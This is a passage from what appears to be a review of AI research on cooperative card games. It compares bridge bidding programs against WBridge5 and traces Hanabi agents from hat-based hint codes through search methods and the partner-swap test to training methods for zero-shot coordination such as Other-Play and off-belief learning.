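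Bayes' rule could in principle replace the first network, but no computer could complete the calculation after more than a few calls. The partner may hold any of about 8 billion hands, and each of the partner's bids depended on the partner's estimate of the player's hand, so the calculation has to be repeated for every earlier bid. Rong and colleagues estimate that an auction of *n* calls would take about (8 × 10⁹)^(*n*/2) steps.

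They left the opponents' cards out of the estimate after finding that these affected the result less than the partner's cards did. They fixed one player's cards and an opponent's, redealt the partner's hand a thousand times, and calculated the double-dummy results. The number of tricks a side could win had a standard deviation above 1.5 in about 90% of cases. When they fixed both partners' hands and redealt only the opponents' cards, the standard deviation was below 1 in about 90% of cases.

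Both networks first learned from about a million tournament games between experts, then improved by playing against earlier versions of themselves on 2 million deals. Over 10,000 deals, the finished bidder beat a version without the estimation network by 1.09 IMPs a deal.

That is a large gain, but Rong and colleagues' second network also added eight layers, so some of the gain may have come from the extra size. Lockhart and colleagues trained a network to predict the partner's cards too, and saw no improvement. A bidding network may be able to infer what it needs about the partner's hand without producing a separate estimate.

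Rong and colleagues' bidder was weak when it had learned only by imitation. Before self-play, the version with both networks lost to the finished one by 2.29 IMPs a deal, and the version with only the bidding network lost by 9.30. Part of the reason may be that tournament experts use many different systems, so a network that learns from all of them could open with one pair's system and reply with another's. Lockhart and colleagues avoided this by imitating a single program, and their imitation lost to WBridge5 by only 0.11 IMPs a deal.

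### Can a program do without human examples?

Kita, Koyamada and colleagues (2024) combined standard methods in *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* to get the best published result against WBridge5 in this line of work. They first trained a network to imitate WBridge5's bidding on a million deals, with WBridge5 set to use Standard American. The network then improved by playing against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Varying the opponents keeps a network from learning to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat an older one.

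The final bidder beat WBridge5 by 1.24 IMPs a board over 1,000 games. When it was trained without the earlier versions as opponents, it won by 0.88. Bidders that Kita and colleagues trained without the imitation stage lost to WBridge5 by more than half an IMP a board, whether or not they had played the earlier versions in training. These bidders lost even though they were given twice as many training steps and a learning rate that suited them better.

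This contradicts an earlier result. Qucheng Gong, Yu Jiang and Yuandong Tian, who later developed joint policy search, reported that a bidder trained entirely through self-play beat WBridge5 by 0.41 IMPs a board. Kita and colleagues tried many training settings but could not reproduce this, and they left the disagreement unresolved.

| Bidder | Training | IMPs per board against WBridge5 | Standard error | Boards |
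|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | Expert games, then self-play | +0.25 | Not given | 64 |
| Gong and colleagues | Self-play only | +0.41 | 0.27 | 64 |
| Tian and colleagues | Self-play, then joint policy search | +0.63 | 0.22 | 1,000 |
| Lockhart and colleagues | Imitation of WBridge5, then repeated search | +0.85 | 0.05 | 10,000 |
| Kita and colleagues | Imitation of WBridge5, then self-play | +1.24 | 0.19 | 1,000 |

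The standard error shows roughly how far luck may have moved an average. Ginsberg put the standard deviation of a single deal at 5.5 IMPs, so the standard error after 64 boards should be about 5.5/√64 = 0.69. Rong and colleagues entered their 64 boards by hand because they could not run WBridge5 automatically, and their lead of 0.25 is too small to show that their bidder was better. The error listed for Gong and colleagues, 0.27 over 64 boards, is surprisingly small. It implies a standard deviation of only about 2 IMPs a deal, while the three larger tests imply between 5 and 7. If the true error was nearer 0.7, Gong and colleagues' bidder may have been no better than WBridge5, and the conflict with Kita and colleagues is much less serious.

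But the result of Tian and colleagues is harder to attribute to luck, because their bidder's lead over 1,000 boards was nearly three times the standard error. Their bidder also began with self-play. Human examples clearly made training easier for Kita and colleagues, but the evidence doesn't show that a program needs such examples to beat WBridge5.

The last two rows also come from different conditions. Kita and colleagues ran WBridge5 at its highest level with its native bidding system, whereas Lockhart and colleagues compared their bidder with a version of WBridge5 that used the Standard American system. They also used only the lower of bridge's two bonus rates for both sides, which keeps score differences small. Earlier studies had mixed the rates. The 0.39 IMP gap between the two results is about twice its standard error, so Kita and colleagues' bidder may well be stronger, but only a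 direct match could confirm it.

### What a lead over WBridge5 measures

Rong and colleagues cite a claim that even 0.1 IMPs a deal is an important improvement in bidding. On the same assumption about luck, a test needs about 12,000 deals to reduce the standard error to half that. By Ginsberg's estimate, an expert is about 1.5 IMPs a deal better than an average club player, and the world's best players are another 0.5 better. A lead of 1.24 over WBridge5 is large on that scale, but it doesn't show that a program bids like an expert, because these studies don't establish how WBridge5 compares with human players.

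Double-dummy scoring is probably a minor source of error over many deals. Rong and colleagues compared double-dummy results with the number of tricks experts actually took in about a million games. The two matched in 55% of games and were within one trick in over 90%. A single trick can still decide whether a contract succeeds, but many of these differences cancel out. Systematic bias is more worrying, because the learned bidders trained on double-dummy results and so may prefer contracts that succeed only when the declarer can see every card. WBridge5 did not train on those results, and Kita and colleagues question whether the comparison is fair to it.

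They also doubt that WBridge5, which last won the world computer championship in 2018, is still a strong enough opponent. Each new bidder in the table has beaten it by more than the one before, as one would expect if the field had spent years improving against an unchanging opponent.

WBridge5 also doesn't know the other pair's bidding system. The rules of bridge require pairs to disclose their systems, but Lockhart and colleagues ignored this requirement, as earlier researchers had. A program that opened 1♥ to show spades could gain points simply because WBridge5 expected hearts. Human opponents would know that the bid showed spades and could adjust their own bids.

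Lockhart and colleagues thought their bidder gained less in this way than earlier ones because it started from an imitation of WBridge5 and stayed fairly close to it. To check, they looked at the roughly 20% of deals on which one side never bid, whichever program held the cards. On those deals, the lead could not come from exploiting WBridge5's mistakes in competitive bidding. The lead there was still 0.37 IMPs, compared with 0.85 overall, so at least part of the improvement was real. The lead on the other deals must have averaged about 0.97. Some of that may come from confusing WBridge5, but contested auctions also give a better bidder more chances to gain, and the check can't separate the two effects.

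Kita and colleagues report no such check. Their bidder also began with human-style examples, but self-play could then change what its bids meant, and their method has no step for explaining those changes to WBridge5. A fairer test would give each pair a description of the other's system and a way to use it.

### Card play and the position in 2026

Computers reached a high standard in card play much earlier. In 1998 GIB competed against 34 of the world's best card players in a contest without bidding at the world championships in France. It led at the halfway point and finished twelfth.

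In 2022 NooK, a program from the French company NukkAI, outscored eight world champions over 800 deals, but the match covered only declarer play. A declarer controls both of the partnership's hands, so has no partner to inform. Since there was no bidding either, the match didn't test how well NooK could exchange information with a partner.

In September 2026, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* tested whether a language model could write good programs for many games, including bridge. The model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, repeatedly revised code for a general search method used in all the games and for a set of rules of thumb for each game, which it worked out from the game's rules. The researchers repeated the process five times, then had pairs of the resulting bridge programs play against pairs of WBridge5.

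WBridge5 won easily. On average, the new programs won 10% to 16% of the boards, depending on how much they searched. Small neural networks with the same kind of search won 5% to 6%. The best result in any of the five runs was 37%, and even then the program lost by an average of 439 points a board, a difference worth 10 IMPs on a single deal.

The worst of the five runs had a fault similar to the one in GIB's rules. Its rules of thumb gave credit for bidding a suit without setting an upper limit, so the program kept bidding up to thirteen-trick contracts it couldn't make. With search, it beat a copy of itself without search on about 80% of boards, but against WBridge5 it won almost no boards and lost more than 5,000 points a board. *Modular Discovery* concludes from its results across ten games that search improves on whatever knowledge a program already has, but can't make up for missing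 knowledge.

These were general game-playing programs, so their losses to WBridge5 don't mean that it is better than the best specialised bidders. Kita and colleagues' network had beaten it two years earlier. Kita and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no program that consistently outperformed top human players at bridge. The 2026 tests included no human players, so they don't show whether this is still true.

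## How did programs reach near-perfect scores in Hanabi, and why did they fail with new partners?

Researchers have tested Hanabi programs both with copies of themselves and with unfamiliar partners, so they can measure the effect of a new partner, which the bridge matches left unclear. When playing with copies of themselves, the best programs average more than 24 out of 25 points. The first programs to score this high did not learn from experience. They used codes for giving hints that people wrote by hand, based on an idea from a puzzle about hats.

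### One hint for four players

*How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (Cox, De Silva and colleagues, 2015) begins with a puzzle in which five people each put on a red or blue hat at random. Each person sees every hat but their own, and they take turns guessing their own colours aloud. If they agree on a code beforehand, four of the five will always be right. The first person says "blue" on seeing an odd number of blue hats and "red" on seeing an even number. That guess is right only half the time, but it lets everyone else work out their own colour. For example, someone who hears "blue" and sees one blue hat among the other three listeners must be wearing red.

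In five-player Hanabi, a hand of four cards takes the place of the hat, and Cox and colleagues use eight "colours", numbered 0 to 7. The numbers 0 to 3 mean "play your first, second, third or fourth card", and 4 to 7 mean "discard" the corresponding card. Players choose the number for a hand by following a fixed list of priorities, starting with playable 5s and then the lowest playable card, so everyone who can see the hand gives it the same number.

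A hint also has eight forms, because the giver chooses one of four teammates and names either a rank or a colour. Rank hints to the four players, counting clockwise, stand for 0 to 3, and colour hints stand for 4 to 7. The giver adds up the numbers of the four hands, divides by 8 and gives the hint that stands for the remainder. Each teammate then subtracts the numbers of the other three teammates' hands, which they can see, to work out the number of their own.

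Suppose the four hands have the numbers 2, 4, 0 and 7. They add up to 13, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 8, so the giver makes a colour hint to the second player.

| Player | Other hands add up to | Remainder | 5 minus remainder | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 + 0 + 7 = 11 | 3 | 2 | Play third card |
| Second | 2 + 0 + 7 = 9 | 1 | 4 | Discard first card |
| Third | 2 + 4 + 7 = 13 | 5 | 0 | Play first card |
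| Fourth | 2 + 4 + 0 = 6 | 6 | −1, which counts as 7 | Discard fourth card |

For one token, the giver sends each of the other four players a separate instruction. The colour the giver names does not matter. If none of the four knows the code and the hint is "your second card is blue", the player who receives it will probably assume the blue card is playable and play it, when the code's instruction was to discard a different card. The other three will think the hint has nothing to do with them. The code also fails if only the giver does not know it. The other four will decode an ordinary hint as if it were a sum, and half of the eight numbers tell a player to play a card.

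An instruction can go out of date even when all the players know the code. If two players both hold a red 2 and are both told to play it, the team loses a life when the second one is played. Cox and colleagues therefore had players obey an instruction less readily once someone else had played a card. In a million simulated games, the team often made two mistakes but never a third, and it averaged 23.00 points.

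Their other code uses the same arithmetic to describe cards. Each hint describes the card in each hand that is most likely to be playable, and the number places that card in one of eight groups of possible cards. Many groups contain only one possibility, so a single hint often identifies a card completely, and a second hint always does unless the card is already useless. This code averaged 24.68 points, with a perfect score in more than 75% of games. Simulated players who cheated by looking at their own cards averaged 24.87. Cox and colleagues thought people could learn the first code with a little practice but would find the second too laborious to use in a real game.

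The programmer Jeff Wu adapted the second code for smaller teams in a program called WTFWThat. In tests by Bard and colleagues, it averaged 24.89 with five players, slightly more than the cheating programs, which followed only simple rules, but only 19.45 with two players. A hat code saves tokens by informing several teammates at once, and a two-player game has only one teammate to inform. Learning programs therefore had the best chance of setting records in the two-player game.

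### Why random moves blur signals

Bard and colleagues trained one program, the Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent, on 20 billion moves, which Bellemare equates to about 166 million hours of human play. It averaged 22.73 points with two players and 16.80 with five. SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules, scored higher in both cases.

One local optimum in Hanabi is to send no signals and ignore any received. A program can escape only by trying new moves, but random moves also mislead the partner, as they did in Yeh and Lin's bridge program.

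Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much damage this does. In the two-player game, an agent has up to 20 possible moves: five plays, five discards and ten hints. Suppose it makes a random move 10% of the time and its best move otherwise. Each move then comes up by accident with probability 0.1/20 = 0.005. Now take a hint that is the best move only when the partner holds a certain kind of hand, one that occurs 1% of the time. Without random moves, the hint would prove that the partner has such a hand. With them, the probability is only

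0.01 × 0.905 / (0.01 × 0.905 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.65,

where 0.905 is the 90% chance of a deliberate hint plus the 0.005 chance of an accidental one. The rarer the hand, the less the partner can trust the hint, so the most specific signals suffer most.

### The two action decoders

The Bayesian Action Decoder, developed for two players, experiments with whole plans instead of single moves (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018, *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Before each turn, both players use only what they both know to calculate the same plan, which assigns a move to every hand the acting player's partner might hold. Even when the plan is a random experiment, both players know it because they generate it from the same random numbers. The acting player looks at the partner's cards and makes the move the plan assigns to that hand. The partner can then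 rule out every hand for which the plan had a different move.

A game starts with about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands, too many to check, so the program keeps separate probabilities for each card and updates them from a few thousand sampled hands. It averaged 23.92 points under the published rules and 24.17 when teams that lost all their lives kept their points. Foerster and colleagues estimate that roughly 40% of the information players had about their cards came from conventions, and the rest from literal hints and counting cards.

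Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder needs no shared plan. During training, each agent picks its best move and the move it will actually make, which is sometimes random. The game carries out only the second move, but the partner sees both, so the partner can learn what the best move signals while the agent still finds out where other moves lead. In the example above, this raises the 0.65 back to 1. After training, the agents stop making random moves, so the two moves are the same and the partner needs no extra information.

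The benefit depended on the number of players. Measured by the best of 13 training runs, the change raised the five-player average from 21.80 to 23.01, but the two-player average only from 23.96 to 24.01. It didn't help with three players. Also training the agents to predict hidden information raised the two-player score to 24.08, the highest any program had reached, but lowered the scores of larger teams. Hu and Foerster's agents matched the Bayesian Action Decoder even without the change, so their two-player scores came mostly from better general learning methods. The agents also used far less computing power, each training on a single machine with two graphics processors.

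### Searching during the game

A trained policy has to cover every situation in the game, so it will handle some of them badly. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced SPARTA, a method that improves on such a policy during play. The players agree beforehand on a policy, called the "blueprint". In the simplest version, one player searches for better moves while the others follow the blueprint.

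The searching player keeps a list of every hand it could be holding, at most about 10 million. After each of its partner's moves, it removes the hands that would have led the blueprint to choose a different move. On its own turn, it tries each legal move on hands sampled from the list and simulates the rest of the game, with everyone following the blueprint. It then makes the move with the highest average score, or the blueprint's move if that scores within 0.05 points of the best. This resembles GIB's method in bridge, except that the searching player has its partner's exact policy, while GIB had only an approximate model of the other players. Adding this search to SmartBot raised its two-player average from 22.99 to 24.21, above every learned program of the time.

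If both players search independently, they do badly, because each interprets the other's moves by a blueprint that the other no longer follows. In SPARTA's second version, the players repeat each other's searches. Suppose Alice moves first. Bob reruns her search for every hand he might be holding, and keeps only the hands for which it produces the move she made. On her next turn, Alice does the same with Bob's search. But his search depended on what he thought he might hold, so even though she can see his cards, she must also work out what she would have done if he had held others.

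Lockhart and colleagues had judged that running one search inside another would take too much computation in bridge. It is feasible in Hanabi because there are fewer possible hands and each new hint rules out many of them. If too many hands are still possible, the players postpone the calculation until later moves rule out more, and only one of them searches in the meantime. With SmartBot as the blueprint, a game took about 90 hours of processor time, compared with 2 hours for the simpler version. With a Simplified Action Decoder policy as the blueprint, the average score was 24.53 with one player searching and 24.61 with two.

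Lerer and colleagues prove that search can lower the expected score by at most

2*T*Δ|*A*| / √*N*,

where *T* is the maximum length of the game, Δ the range of possible scores, |*A*| the number of moves available and *N* the number of simulations at each turn. For a game of 65 turns, with 25 points at stake and 20 possible moves, this comes to 65,000/√*N*. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than one point would take over 4 billion simulations a turn, while the simpler version ran about 150,000 in a whole game. The proof shows that enough simulation makes the search safe, but the evidence that it helps at realistic budgets comes from the experiments.

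The table gives average scores in self-play, counting a lost game as zero. The last row comes from *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022), which collected the best results up to that time.

| Program | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-written rules) | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
| WTFWThat (hat code) | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
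| Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| Bayesian Action Decoder | 23.92 | – | – | – |
| Simplified Action Decoder | 24.08 | 23.93 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| Learned policy, one player searching | 24.53 | 24.61 | 24.49 | 23.91 |
| Learned policy, both players searching | 24.61 | – | – | – |
| WTFWThat with SPARTA | – | 24.83 | 24.96 | 24.94 |

*Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) describes the method with the best two-player score in that collection, 24.62. The program briefly retrains its policy for its current situation. The method beat SPARTA by only 0.01, probably because so little room for improvement was left, but it won by much more on a harder variant of the game.

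### What "superhuman" meant

Facebook AI (2019) announced SPARTA as the first Hanabi program to exceed elite human performance. It based the claim on the judgement of experienced players who had evaluated the program, not on a contest with a human team. Lerer and colleagues write that no reliable statistics on top players exist. Experienced players told them that the best pairs might get a perfect score in 60% to 70% of two-player games when aiming for one. SPARTA got one in 75.5% of games, although it was optimized for a high average score.

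Human performance is hard to measure because people online often abandon a game once they can no longer score 25 points, as Bard and colleagues observed. People at a table can also learn from a teammate's glances and hesitations. But by default, the software Bard and colleagues released for training Hanabi agents keeps track of what past hints have revealed, which people have to remember.

Two copies of SPARTA, then, plausibly outscore an established human pair, though by an uncertain margin. But this doesn't show how well one copy would play with a person. Lerer and colleagues state that their method assumes perfect knowledge of the partner's policy. In the version where both players search, a human partner would have to reproduce the program's calculations, down to the random numbers. Facebook AI acknowledged that all its results came from self-play. It added that search had made programs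 cope better with human partners in informal testing, but gave no figures.

### The partner-swap test

Bard and colleagues had already tested how learned agents perform with new partners. They took the ten best Actor-Critic agents from separate training runs and one Rainbow agent, and had every possible pair play 1,000 games. Paired with a copy of itself, each agent averaged about 20 points or more. Scores fell sharply with other partners, and some agents scored almost nothing with any of them. The results were similar in four-player games, where one agent joined three copies of another.

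The new two-player teams averaged 2 or 3 points, according to Bellemare. A simple hand-written strategy that gives hints at random averages 5.1, so these agents would have done better with no code for their hints than with two conflicting ones. Counting lost games as zero makes the drop look larger, since a pair that plays ten cards correctly and then loses its third life scores nothing. Bard and colleagues note that this rule matters much more for mixed teams than in self-play. Still, the agents did lose all three lives with new partners, which rarely happened when they played with copies of themselves.

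Agents trained by the same method can misunderstand each other because they use hints differently. After one Actor-Critic agent gave a colour hint, its partner discarded its own fourth card on the next move between 37% and 45% of the time, depending on the colour, though that discard made up only 10% of moves overall. In effect, naming any colour meant "you can throw away your fourth card". Another agent trained by the same method used different colours to show which card to play. If the first agent says "blue" to the second, the second may play a card the first didn't mean it to play.

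Other programs gave colours other meanings. The Bayesian Action Decoder used "red" or "yellow" to signal that the partner's newest card was playable, and the partner played it more than 80% of the time. After "blue", the partner discarded its newest card more than a quarter of the time. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a code in which "blue" means "play the first card from the left".

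Even a mostly sensible code can cause trouble with a new partner. David Wu, who wrote a Hanabi program with human-style conventions, studied the Bayesian Action Decoder's games and found most of its hints sensible and explainable. But its players discarded their newest card by default and relied on their partner to warn them if that card was a 5 or the last of its kind. The warnings were so consistent that if the partner did almost anything else, the player concluded that the card was safe to discard. A new partner who didn't know this habit could make a reasonable move and cause the player to discard a 5.

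This is also why programs that infer the most from their partners' moves are so vulnerable with unfamiliar partners. SmartBot assumes that its teammates use SmartBot's rules, and with other teammates it can conclude that one of its cards can't be any card in the deck. When Bard and colleagues paired it with Actor-Critic agents, it crashed every time because those agents made moves it assumed nobody would make. Simple repairs stopped the crashes, but the team then scored zero. SPARTA would be at similar risk with a stranger. If the partner makes a move the blueprint would not have made, the search can remove the player's true hand from its list of possible hands and plan around hands the player doesn't have.

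Separate training runs can produce nearly the same strategy, as they did for Rainbow agents, which mostly used rank hints to show that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suggest this is partly because the agents remembered only the last move, which left them fewer strategies to discover. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* found that Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) agents played well with themselves but failed with every other SAD agent, and that more complex networks produced more varied strategies and lower cross-play scores. Features that help an agent in self-play can therefore make it a worse partner for other agents.

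The test did not show whether a program could learn a new partner's code. Bard and colleagues recommend first letting an agent observe ten of its future teammates' games, but the agents they tested had no way to use such examples. There was already some evidence that adapting could help. At a 2018 Hanabi competition, James Goodman's program estimated which of several known policies its teammates were using, and it won the mixed-team contest. Bard and colleagues doubt it would have done as well with teammates whose rules were unpublished.

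### What later work changed

By 2021, self-play scores were so close to the maximum that they could no longer separate good methods from better ones, and many researchers turned to cross-play. Some looked for training methods that avoid arbitrary codes, such as Other-Play and off-belief learning. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) instead adapted SPARTA, using a blueprint that imitated human players and penalising the search for departing from it. The resulting program scored much higher in self-play than the imitation alone and predicted people's moves at least as accurately. A program can therefore become stronger without abandoning human conventions, although predicting a person's moves is easier than cooperating with them.

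Researchers are now questioning the partner-swap test as well. Bard and colleagues' ten Actor-Critic agents shared the same code and settings and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Agents built independently by two laboratories would also differ in their engineering choices. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how well methods for cooperating with new partners hold up when implementation details change.

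## Can agents be trained to cooperate without prior agreement?

The agents in the partner-swap test failed because each training run had developed its own conventions. Researchers have since developed training methods that lead separate runs to compatible policies. In two-player Hanabi, agents trained with the best of these methods now average 24.45 points with partners from other runs, compared with 24.48 with copies of themselves. But both partners in that test learned by the same method, and scores can fall by many points when partners learned by different methods.

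### What should designers agree on?

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* frames zero-shot coordination as a problem for engineers. Several designers will build agents separately, and the agents will have to cooperate in games that nobody can specify yet. The designers can't coordinate their agents' policies, but they can agree on a training method, so they have to decide which one to use. Self-driving cars from different companies face a similar problem when they meet in an unfamiliar traffic situation. As Hayler and colleagues describe zero-shot coordination, the agreed method must not depend on the game. Otherwise, a method for Cat and Dog could simply include the instruction "on means cat".

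The paper on Other-Play illustrates the question with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. They score only if they pull the same lever, which earns 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained through self-play settle on one of the nine, which pay more. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers from each other, so agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. If the designers of both agents recognize this problem, their agents can pull the tenth lever and score 0.9 every time.

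The tenth lever is a good choice only if the partner's designer reasoned the same way. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compare this with ad hoc teamwork, where partners may be of any kind. An agent trained to do well with many self-play agents would pull one of the nine levers at random, because none of its partners would pull the tenth.

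### Other-Play

Other-Play makes one change to the score that self-play tries to maximise. In self-play, training looks for a pair of policies *x* and *y* with the highest average score *u*(*x*, *y*). Other-Play instead maximises

the average of *u*(*x*, *φ*(*y*)) over all symmetries *φ*.

A symmetry is a relabelling of the moves, cards and observations that leaves the game's rules and scores unchanged, and *φ*(*y*) is the partner's policy after that relabelling. In the lever game, the symmetries shuffle the nine equal levers. A pair that always pulls lever 3 scores 1 in self-play, but under Other-Play the partner's lever 3 could be any of the nine, so the pair's average score is 0.11. A pair that always pulls the tenth lever still scores 0.9.

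The argument for designers to agree on Other-Play applies when they share no labels. A training method is then as likely to produce one relabelled version of a policy as any other, because nothing in the game distinguishes the versions. When agents from two designers play together, their expected score is therefore an average over relabellings of both players. Relabelling both players in the same way doesn't change the score, so relabelling only one gives the same average, which Other-Play maximises.

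Rearranging Hanabi's five colours leaves the game unchanged, which gives 5! = 120 symmetries. During training, the colours are shuffled separately for each player in every game. Suppose Alice tries a code in which "red" means "play your newest card" and "blue" means "discard it". When she names red, Bob may see green in one game and white in the next, so he can't learn the code. He can still use the literal meaning of her hint, because the stacks on the table are recoloured in the same way as his cards.

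Other-Play still allows arbitrary codes if they treat all colours alike. One agent trained with it used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". The Actor-Critic agent described earlier, whose colour hints all meant "you can throw away your fourth card", could have learned that habit under Other-Play too. Codes based on rank are also possible, because a 1 and a 5 have different roles in the game, so swapping them isn't a symmetry. Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play agents consistently learned to use rank hints to tell a partner to play a card.

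The method still made a large difference. The researchers trained 12 agents of each type, using four network designs, and paired every agent with the other 11 of its type. Agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder averaged 2.52 points in these pairings, and adding Other-Play raised this to 15.32. Without Other-Play, an extra training task in which the agents predicted whether each of their own cards was playable raised the average to 17.65. With both changes, the agents averaged 22.07. Self-play scores stayed close to 24 throughout, so the agents became much better at playing with new partners while remaining almost as good with familiar ones.

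One drawback is that somebody has to tell the program what the symmetries are. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding them automatically is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, a well-known problem for which no known method is fast in every case. This is a minor obstacle in card games, where the colours or suits are obviously interchangeable. For less obvious cases, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, mention a method that learns approximate symmetries, though it may miss some.

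### When several policies tie

The argument for Other-Play assumes that only one policy has the highest average. Treutlein and colleagues show that this assumption can fail, using a two-round game with two levers. In each round, the players score 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. They see each other's first choice before making the second.

The players cannot tell the levers apart, so in the first round they can only guess, and they average 0. If they match, they can use that shared history in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever. They match half the time, and either rule then always wins the second round, so each rule averages 0.5 over the whole game. The two rules score equally under Other-Play, and separate training runs produced both. When a player who repeats is paired with one who switches, they lose the second round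 after every match and average −0.5.

Treutlein and colleagues first fixed this with a tie-breaker. Each designer trains several policies, gives each one a number using the same randomly generated function, and keeps the policy with the highest number. In tests with up to 32 policies per designer, partners from different runs did almost as well as possible. They also proved that Other-Play with a suitable tie-breaker is the best possible solution to the problem as first defined.

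But Treutlein and colleagues considered this answer unsatisfactory. Designers who can share an arbitrary function have in effect agreed on a code, which the problem was supposed to forbid. A tie-breaker based on a natural preference, such as repeating a choice that has just worked, would be easier to defend. In another of their games, no tie-breaker gives a sensible result. One player has an extra task in the last round, which makes the two players distinguishable. Every policy that is best under Other-Play has one particular player switch levers after a mismatch, and the choice of player seems arbitrary. The researchers would prefer both players to choose at random again until they match, but Other-Play never produces this policy because it scores lower.

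They therefore proposed a stricter version of the problem. Designers may agree on general ideas for a training method, but each must then build an agent independently, without sharing code, settings or random numbers. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is vague.

This version needs a harder test than pairing agents that differ only in their random numbers. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* reports such a test of Other-Play in Yokai, a newer cooperative game. The researchers built 22 versions of the training program, varying details such as the number of network layers and how the learning rate changed over time. They trained eight agents with each version, then discarded the 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with themselves. The remaining agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85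 with partners from different versions, a difference well within the margin of error.

This is good evidence that small engineering differences need not ruin Other-Play. It is weaker evidence about designers who have never met, since one team wrote all the versions and chose which details to vary. The researchers also tested only one game and one method for zero-shot coordination. In Hanabi, changing a single training choice has shifted other methods' cross-play scores by five to nine points.

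### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, requires no list of symmetries. It controls how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. In Hanabi, training works as follows:

1. Choose a base policy, normally one that makes legal moves at random.
2. Train a belief model, a network that predicts a player's own hidden cards from everything that player has seen, as if the base policy had made all the past moves.
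3. Train a new policy. When a player has to move, the program uses the belief model to deal that player an imagined hand. It then tries the move, has the partner reply using the new policy, and values the move by how the imagined game continues.
4. Use the new policy as the base and repeat the process to produce the next level.

The value of a move is the average future score if the base policy made every earlier move and the new policy makes every later one. In ordinary self-play, a single policy makes all the moves.

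At level 1, players read hints literally, because a random player has no reason to choose one hint over another. In the earlier red-hint example, the chance that the card is playable therefore stays at 0.3.

Level 1 players still give useful hints because they expect their partner to make good use of true facts later. If Alice wants Bob to play a red 1, she can tell him its colour and then its rank. At level 2, Bob interprets Alice's hints as those of a level 1 player, who tends to share facts about useful cards. Hearing "red" can therefore raise his estimate that the card is playable. He can also infer that if Alice passes up a move that looks good to him, she has probably seen a reason against it. Conventions can thus return at higher levels, but each level's conventions build on the level below.

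Hu and colleagues prove that, in theory, off-belief learning gives the same result to everyone who starts from the same base policy. In self-play, what a player should believe depends on the partner's policy, and the best policy depends on what players believe. Several combinations can be consistent, which is how "on means cat" and "on means dog" both arise. Off-belief learning avoids this circularity because beliefs depend only on the base policy, which is already fixed. The best final move then follows from the rules and those beliefs, and the values of earlier moves can be worked out from there, back to the start of the game. To avoid arbitrary choices between equally good moves, the policy gives them equal probability. Each move's probability is proportional to exp(*Q*/*T*), where *Q* is the move's value and *T* is a small positive number that must be the same for every designer.

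In Cat and Dog, the level 1 agents all removed the barrier, as the theory predicts. Separate runs began to diverge at higher levels. Hu and colleagues attribute this to situations that came up so rarely in training that the agents' estimates for them were unreliable. Each level then amplified the errors of the one below.

In two-player Hanabi, runs stayed much closer together:

| Level | Self-play | Cross-play |
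|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

The level 1 score shows that two players can earn nearly 21 points with almost no conventions. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. They knew only the rank of about 28%, and the cases that Hu and colleagues inspected were safe to play whatever the colour. The later levels gained about three points, while relying more on inference. The convention gap measures how much less often plays fail than literal information predicts. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) report in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that this gap rises from 1.57 percentage points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5.

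### Where off-belief learning breaks down

The proof of a unique result covers only games where players take turns. In the lever game, players choose at the same time and have no past moves to interpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and may settle on any of the nine equal levers. Hu and colleagues suggest treating one player as moving first and hiding that move from the other, who then assumes the first player chose according to the base policy. This restores a unique result, but it can depend on who goes first, so the designers would also have to agree on the order.

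Off-belief learning can also be too cautious. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) tested it on hint-guess, a game in which partners have to coordinate through messages that carry no penalty, and attributed its poor fit to the fact that it is meant to prevent such messages from acquiring a meaning. That caution saves 15 points in Cat and Dog whenever the codes would have clashed, but it removes the main way to cooperate in hint-guess.

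The higher levels are a partial answer, since they restore inferences that a partner trained in the same way will share. But the agent learns those inferences before the game begins. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people also adapt to each other and create conventions during a game, and that off-belief learning doesn't capture this. Zero-shot coordination allows such conventions, and Treutlein and colleagues point out that good policies for it often create them, as when players match levers by luck and then repeat their choice.

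### K-level reasoning and varied partners

K-level reasoning also starts with a random player and builds up in levels, but each level learns the best response to the level below. A level 1 agent therefore expects its partner to move at random for the rest of the game as well, so it has no reason to give that partner a hint. Level 1 agents averaged only about 4 points with copies of themselves, while level 1 agents trained with off-belief learning scored almost 21.

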